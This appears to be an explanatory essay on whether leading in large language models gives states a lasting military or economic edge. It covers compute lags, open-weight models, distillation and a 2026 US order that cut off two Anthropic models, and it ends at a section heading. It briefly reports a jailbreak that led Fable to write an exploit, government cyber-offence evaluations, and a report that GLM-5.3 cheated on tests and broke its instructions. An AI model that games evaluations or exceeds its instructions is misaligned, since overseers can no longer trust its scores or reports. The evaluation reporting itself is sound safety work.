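# Whether access to large language models gives states a lasting military or economic edge

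## The question, the terms and the two arguments

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text. People use them for programming, translation, research and much other computer work. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable ones. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether leading in this technology gives a state a military or economic advantage that rivals cannot soon match.

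Some argue that no lead in AI can last, because any determined state can get chips and trained models. Others argue that a lead can last, because rivals lack skilled people and their unwritten know-how. The US and Chinese governments both act as though leading in AI were worth a great deal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2025 US executive order that pledges to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told China to take the high ground in core AI technologies.

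### What goes into a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text. The program calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build the answer.

Training produces the weights. Engineers start with random numbers, run the model over an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to make the correct next fragment more likely. Further rounds of training reward useful answers. Inference means running the finished model. Each answer costs little, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without understanding how the weights were produced.

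The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, attributes progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Data is the text, images and machine-generated material from which a model learns.

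Algorithms are harder to define, because they include everything that engineers know about building models well. In the RAND Corporation study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Weights are stored in a file that a thief can copy whole, whereas an insight may be spread across source code, messages, experimental records and people's memories. Even so, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. Part of what engineers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing the work and could not fully write it down.

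### Four levels of access

The easiest way for a state to have a frontier model is to use one as a service. Users send text and get text back, and the state needs no AI chips of its own. A model offered this way is called closed if the developer keeps the weights to itself. The state has no control over the service, which the developer or the developer's government can end.

A state can instead run its own copy. It needs chips for inference and the model's weights, which it may license, steal, or download if the developer has published them (an open-weight model). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the cost of doing this for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. No foreign government can switch off such a copy, but it does not improve as developers build more capable models.

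Training a comparable model means producing one's own weights to match an existing model. This costs far more, although the state at least knows it can be done. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Because training to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, they think a determined state can always build "last year's model".

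Advancing the frontier is harder still, because there is no finished example to imitate. Researchers have to find out which of many ideas work at scale, and they use up compute on the ones that fail. Woodward and Rogoyski think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to doing this independently. They call those two producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

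Most disputes about whether a rival "has caught up" confuse these levels. For example, falling prices are strong evidence that followers can soon afford to use or rebuild an older model, but almost no evidence about who will reach the next level of capability first. Abiri reports that the cost of inference fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024, and that matching OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year of its release, but $450,000 two years later.

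### What would make an edge last

A state has a military edge if models let its armed forces do things that a rival's forces cannot, or do the same things so much faster or more cheaply that the outcome of a conflict changes. It has an economic edge if models raise its output, or its firms' share of world markets, above its rivals'. A better model gives a state either edge only through adoption, which means putting the technology to regular use across an economy or an armed force.

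Suppose a rival matches the leader's model after a lag of L years. If the leader takes A years to put its model to use and the rival takes B years, the leader's head start in actual use is L + B − A. With a lag of 1.2 years, and if both take three years to adopt, the head start is 1.2 years. If the rival adopts in two years instead of three, the head start shrinks to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

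An edge is lasting if it persists after rivals have had time to match the model and put it to use. There seem to be two ways to get one. The leader can use its head start to gain something a rival cannot get by building an equal model, such as victory in a war or customers who are hard to win back. Or it can renew the lead by making sure it already has a newer model in service each time a rival matches the old one.

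### The argument that no edge lasts

Put as premises and a conclusion, the first argument runs:

1. The compute needed for any given capability falls fast, and chips get cheaper.
2. Trained models, methods and chips cross borders, through sales, open releases, leaks and hiring.
3. So any state that makes a serious effort soon reaches the leader's present level and can put it to use.
4. An edge that ends when rivals do this is not a lasting one.
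5. So leading in language models gives no lasting edge.

Abiri gives a version of this as part of a larger case against the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a state should drop safety rules to win the AI race. That belief is sensible only if moving faster for a short time produces a durable lead, if regulation slows developers appreciably, and if reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. Abiri rejects all three claims, and concludes on the first that advantages last "months, not decades". The evidence is a list of ways that rivals can catch up. Training and inference get cheaper, developers publish their research openly, material is stolen or leaked, researchers change employers, and Chinese firms have responded to export controls by learning to do more with fewer chips.

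Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The US lead over China on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But no model can score above 100 percent, so two models near that limit will look alike even if one is a year ahead.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 5. Rivals can reach the leader's present level on schedule and still be behind, because the leader will have advanced in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the same efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year. This applies to the biggest spender too, which keeps discovering new capabilities first while existing ones spread.

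Whether being a generation behind matters depends on the use. Where a task has a ceiling, the follower does catch up for practical purposes. Programs passed 99 percent accuracy at reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, for example, and further gains are worth very little. In a direct contest, however, even a small lead can matter. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a marginal advantage in speed can take the profit. War is somewhat similar, so the first argument holds only if being a generation behind does little harm and the leader fails to turn its temporary lead into decisive benefits. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought such benefits, but argues separately that it would not.

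### The argument that know-how holds the lead

The second argument starts from what chips and weights do not supply:

1. To train a comparable model, and still more to advance the frontier, a state needs people who know how.
2. Much of what they know is tacit, so it spreads only when they move or when others learn by doing the same work.
3. Such people are few, and a leading state can attract and keep them.
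4. So skilled people are the binding constraint for rivals, meaning the input whose shortage limits the result, so that more of anything else helps little.
5. So an edge can last even when models and chips spread.

Few researchers matter to frontier AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts their number at thousands or tens of thousands and describes their skills as rare. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise list the frontier laboratories' accumulated know-how among the things that money alone does not buy.

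Premise 3 is the doubtful one. Abiri uses the same fact about tacit knowledge to support the opposite conclusion, arguing that trade secret law and confidentiality agreements may protect specific information but do not stop employees from taking general expertise with them when they leave. Both sides agree that the knowledge is in people's heads but disagree about whether those people will stay where they are.

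Premise 4 is also disputed. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference with better ideas or by copying. Ho thinks it probably can't, because testing ideas takes compute and the companies with the most compute also hire the most sought-after researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If Ho is right, compute is the binding constraint, and researchers tend to go where it is. An edge could then last as long as the compute gap does, which contradicts the first argument without supporting the second.

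Knowing how to train large language models can give a state an edge only in uses where a frontier model makes a difference, because a downloaded model is good enough for the rest.

### How long is the lag?

Both arguments depend on how long "soon" is, and a simple formula gives a first estimate. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If new methods halve the physical compute needed for some capability, the same chips yield twice the effective compute.

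Let the leader have effective compute E today and the follower E/k, and let both grow g-fold a year. After L years the follower has (E/k) × g^L. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals E, which is when g^L = k. Taking logarithms:

lag = ln k / ln g years

The lag is proportional to the logarithm of k, so a hundredfold disadvantage makes it only twice as long as a tenfold one. Faster growth on both sides shortens the lag in years, but a follower with a tenfold disadvantage still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

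The lag can be illustrated with k = 10. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.83-fold improvement a year. If methods improve at that rate and physical compute does not grow, the lag is ln 10 / ln 2.83, or 2.2 years. If each side's physical compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, g is about 7.1 and the lag drops to 1.2 years.

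The eight-month figure describes 2012 to 2023 and is uncertain even for that period. Its 95 percent interval runs from five to fourteen months, so the lag from methods alone could be from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The figure also leaves out gains made after the main training run, which have since become important. Newer estimates are mostly higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto one scale and compared them with training compute. They found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho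 guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The highest estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They are based on the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability from 2023 to 2025.

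| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Lag at k = 10, methods only | Lag at k = 10, compute also growing 2.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | 2.83× | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10× | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60× | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

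The lags in the table are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured, but they are plausible. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023. On any of these figures, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is at most one to two years behind, unless nearly all the improvement comes from better methods.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula holds only if both sides grow at the same rate. If methods improve 2.83-fold a year for everyone, but the leader's stock of chips grows 3.5-fold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the lag lengthens from 1.2 years to 1.7 within three years and keeps lengthening.

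The lag also depends on whether the follower has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier developers have largely stopped publishing theirs. OpenAI, for example, described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. If a follower has a tenth of the chips and its methods are a year out of date, k is 28 and the lag is 1.7 years instead of 1.2. By this estimate, keeping methods secret for a year adds about six months to the lead.

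States with little compute may do worse still, since they may gain less from each new method than the leader does. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest comes from a few innovations that save more compute in larger training runs, mainly the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions about large models extrapolate over five orders of magnitude.

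A last complication is that followers learn from leaders. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research, at a steady speed a, and partly by copying the leader (diffusion), which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less to copy, and the follower's speed falls towards a. If u = δG/a at the moment the leader stops, catch-up time divided by calendar lag equals (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. This ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing and rises with its reliance on copying.

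Gan's illustration takes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those numbers imply that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share, but if it is roughly right, a follower six months behind would need a year to match the leader's present level once the leader stopped supplying anything new to copy. The follower also can't overtake the leader by copying, since diffusion ends when the gap closes, so it could stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

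## Open-weight models and distillation

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose much of its lead in two ways, neither of which requires its consent. Another developer may publish the weights of a model that is almost as good, or a rival may train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to customers, which is called distillation. Any state can download published weights and have a finished model, but distillation helps only those that can already train one.

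### Running a downloaded model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description that accompanies the weights, gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so the file comes to:

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

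To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of the AI chips themselves. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, estimates that this takes about 1.56 terabytes, or twelve of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. Ten chips, with 1.41 terabytes, would be just enough on paper. Part of the difference is that the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. The chips also need spare memory for the text they are processing, and Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens at once. A realistic minimum is probably two standard servers with eight chips each.

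Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that rate, the sixteen chips needed to run one copy of the model would cost $0.5 to $0.8 million. Most of the cost of government-wide use comes from staff, secure buildings and the need for many copies, since each copy can serve only a limited number of people at a time. Even a hundred copies would take only 1,600 chips, less than 2 percent of such a cluster.

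Each answer also takes little computing. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of them, so it uses just 104 billion of its weights per token. Each of those weights requires about two arithmetic operations, for a total of roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A training run of 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 was the first to pass, uses as much arithmetic as generating nearly 50 trillion tokens with Kimi K3.

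As the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can also train it further for their own tasks, so a downloaded model can still improve in narrow ways.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes much further, arguing that open models have reached frontier performance and that training large models therefore gives no durable advantage. Grogan adds that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, which is right for any model already downloaded. The claim of equal performance relies on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. Grogan contrasts its reported training cost of under $6 million with a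 forecast of $5 to $10 billion for frontier models, a roughly thousandfold difference. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled. That tenfold saving is impressive but far smaller than the cost comparison suggests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses public scores on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

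An open model's lag looks shortest when measured at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but its lag has grown by one day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

Governments have studied cybersecurity most closely. AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has compared models' general and cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a scale that combines the results of many security tests. The table gives the results. GLM is a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

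| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
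| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

Other general measures give similar estimates. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By Mozilla's fit, the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

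It's hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. But Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

It is also unclear whether cyber abilities spread more slowly than others. The two Epoch AI figures suggest they do, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on the cyber scale come from only a few tests.

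Amazon's result suggests that compute isn't the only thing that matters. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its model, Ergo, was further behind than that of Moonshot, a Chinese company with far fewer. Perhaps Amazon spent little on Ergo or wanted it to be cheap to run. But Amazon may also lack some of Moonshot's know-how, or Moonshot may have learned more from other companies' models.

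### The joint test of Kimi K3

Measuring a difference in ability as a lag in months can hide how large the difference is. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly gave Kimi K3 two tests that closed models had already taken (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model that is told about a software flaw can turn it into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each milestone toward an attack. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32 percent and 24 percent. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

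The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while two closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

These results are preliminary, and the institutes list reasons for caution. The simulated network has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route to the target. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 meant the institutes could run only some of their tests, so the model's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

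Ten attempts is also a very small sample, so one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The difference on the final exploit milestone, 0 against 20 out of 41, is much less likely to be due to chance.

In July, then, open-weight models seemed to lack an ability that the best closed models had, rather than having a weaker form of it. That changed about two months later, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had announced the first such model, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber scale, at 160 against 165, while the best closed models had reached 171.

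Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used the five months before a comparable open model existed to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Any they fixed will stay fixed after rivals catch up, though rivals who use the same software can install the fixes too.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose the leader keeps a model to itself for h months before release, the follower keeps its own for f months, and the measured lag between the releases is M months. The follower's researchers are then M + h − f months behind the leader's, and a third state that waits to download the follower's model is M + h months behind. If M is 3, h is 2 and f is 1, the follower is four months behind and the third state is five. Nobody outside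 the companies knows h and f well.

Followers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a model's weights for safety reasons.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with the customer version of Claude Fable 5, which includes a system that passes some requests to another model. Kimi K3 won one long programming test by 42 to 35, but Fable 5's system had passed requests to the other model on 35 percent of the tasks. This comparison shows what a foreign customer can get, while the joint test, run with safeguards off, better indicates what the developer has and what its government could have.

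A model's reliability matters more when failures have consequences. An attacker who can try ten times unnoticed has a 65 percent chance of at least one success even if each attempt has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding, so a weak model may be enough. But if the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker needs a model that usually succeeds. Ordinary work also requires a reliable model when someone has to find and fix each mistake. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that.

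Some test scores overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but also broke its instructions. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. The private figure is probably more accurate for new problems, though the two groups of tests may also measure different things.

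Even without any tuning, the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 at finding information on the web (91.2 to 88.0) but does worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (43.5 to 53.3 without tools). A state relying on Kimi K3 would therefore be further behind if it wanted a research assistant than if it wanted a search tool. The tasks people care about also change. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on the previous ones.

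None of this matters for much work, because an older model is good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to handle 95 percent of companies' requests eventually. AISI's figures suggest that cost might be a reason. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro.

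### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer first collects prompts on whatever it wants its model to get better at, such as mathematics, programming or answering questions about documents. It sends them to a stronger model, usually called the teacher, and records the answers, including any written reasoning. It can test some answers, for instance by running the code, and discard those that are wrong. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining prompts and answers.

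This is the usual training procedure with different text. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing those before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the stricter, original sense of the word, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it chose. A rival's customer generally gets only the text.

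Distillation saves computation because the student model doesn't have to search for good answers itself. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries. If it learned by trial and error, it would need about a hundred attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from. A teacher model that is right 80 percent of the time produces one in 1.25 attempts on average, and its developer has already paid for the training that made it this accurate.

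Distillation requires a modest amount of text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

### What transfers, and how much it saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token. These are the percentages of correct answers on a test of competition-style mathematics (MATH) and a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science (GPQA):

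| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student model kept most of the mathematical ability but little of the scientific ability, which was tested with questions where guessing would score 25 percent. Mathematics of this kind depends on a limited set of methods that a small model can learn from examples. Science questions also require many facts, and a small model has less room to store them. OpenAI's "mini" models similarly often do worse than the full-sized ones at recalling knowledge.

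The savings vary just as much. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that distillation cut the compute needed for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but the compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of only several. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, on evidence it calls shoddy. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a 3.3-fold one. With effective compute growing about sevenfold a year, the formula for the lag, ln k / ln g, then gives a little over seven months instead of fourteen. That is close to the average lag of Chinese models since 2023, but the threefold figure is an assumption, so this shows only that distillation could plausibly matter a great deal.

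The developer of a student model sees the teacher's answers, but not the teacher's training data, code or failed experiments. It also needs a capable model of its own to start from. To get good at long tasks, a model usually has to be trained on its own successful and failed attempts, so the developer needs practice environments and the compute to run them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit results. This would make sense if the public versions of US models refuse requests for exploits, since a model distilled from them would have few examples to learn from. But GLM-5.3 acquired the ability to develop exploits soon afterwards, and it isn't publicly known whether it did so by distillation or by practice.

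Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the teacher model's answers don't include solutions to problems it can't solve. It can still help indirectly, because a developer that uses less compute to catch up has more left for its own research. The leader can keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers, which leaves followers only older models to copy but loses the leader sales.

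US developers can also copy advances from Chinese ones. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's new design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and it has published the design. US developers can use it on many more chips than Moonshot has.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

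Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The published evidence can't settle how much distillation from US models improves Chinese models. That would require knowing how much of a Chinese model's training text came from US models, and how well the same model would have done without it. The lags are only weak evidence, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 even though Meta had plenty of compute of its own.

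If Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to distilling US models, US developers could lengthen their lead by restricting who uses their best models. If Chinese developers owe more to their own research, the same restrictions would reduce US developers' sales and gain them little time. In either case, the restrictions would not affect open-weight models already published, which anyone can distill without an account that a developer could close.

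### If developers stop publishing

New open-weight models will be available only if companies keep publishing them, and they may stop. Meta, once the main advocate of open weights, has backed away from them, though it has said it will eventually publish versions of its newer models. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu moved towards openness, publishing its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success. Publishing a model attracts users and outside improvements, but it also lets other companies sell access to it without having paid to train it. Chinese developers also need chips, which US export controls restrict.

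Governments may also restrict the use of open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning Chinese ones in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop American companies from using or hosting these models, and US pressure might lead allies to adopt similar bans. It could not delete copies elsewhere and would have no direct effect on China's own use. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable but also more politically exposed fallback for dependent states than people commonly assume.

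If developers stopped publishing model weights, a state that relied on downloading them and was three months behind at the last release would be fifteen months behind a year later, unless it could train its own models or buy access to someone else's.

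## Access to closed models and how governments can cut it off

A state that can't train its own frontier model and doesn't want to rely on whatever weights companies publish can buy access to a closed model. Access is cheap and gives the state the newest models soon after release. But in June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of these models overnight, for allies as well as rivals.

### How a foreign customer reaches a closed model

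A customer opens an account with the developer, accepts its terms of use, and uses the model through an app or directly from its own software. It can also buy access from a cloud company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as sellers, at $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. A ministry that sends ten million tokens a day and gets two million back would pay $160 a day.

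The developer can close an account, refuse certain requests, or limit a model to chosen customers. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than Fable, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms that this still applied to Mythos 5.1 in September. The developer may also record what customers send. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A foreign government might not want its own files kept this way.

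The developer's home government can stop the service altogether, and buying through a second cloud company does not protect against this. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers of the major cloud platforms all lost access to the two models at the same time in June, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. The customers' contracts usually gave them no remedy.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but anyone could buy Fable, while Mythos went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

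On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use two of Anthropic's models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

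The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique made Fable identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit, including one of its own small models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order didn't keep that particular ability from anyone, since the Commerce Department could not withdraw a Chinese model.

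On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to supply its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first.

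The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, as well as computing power for its research. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for foreign Glasswing partners.

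The direct damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But foreign governments worried that a similar letter could take away a model they had relied on for years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

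### Why the order was legally new

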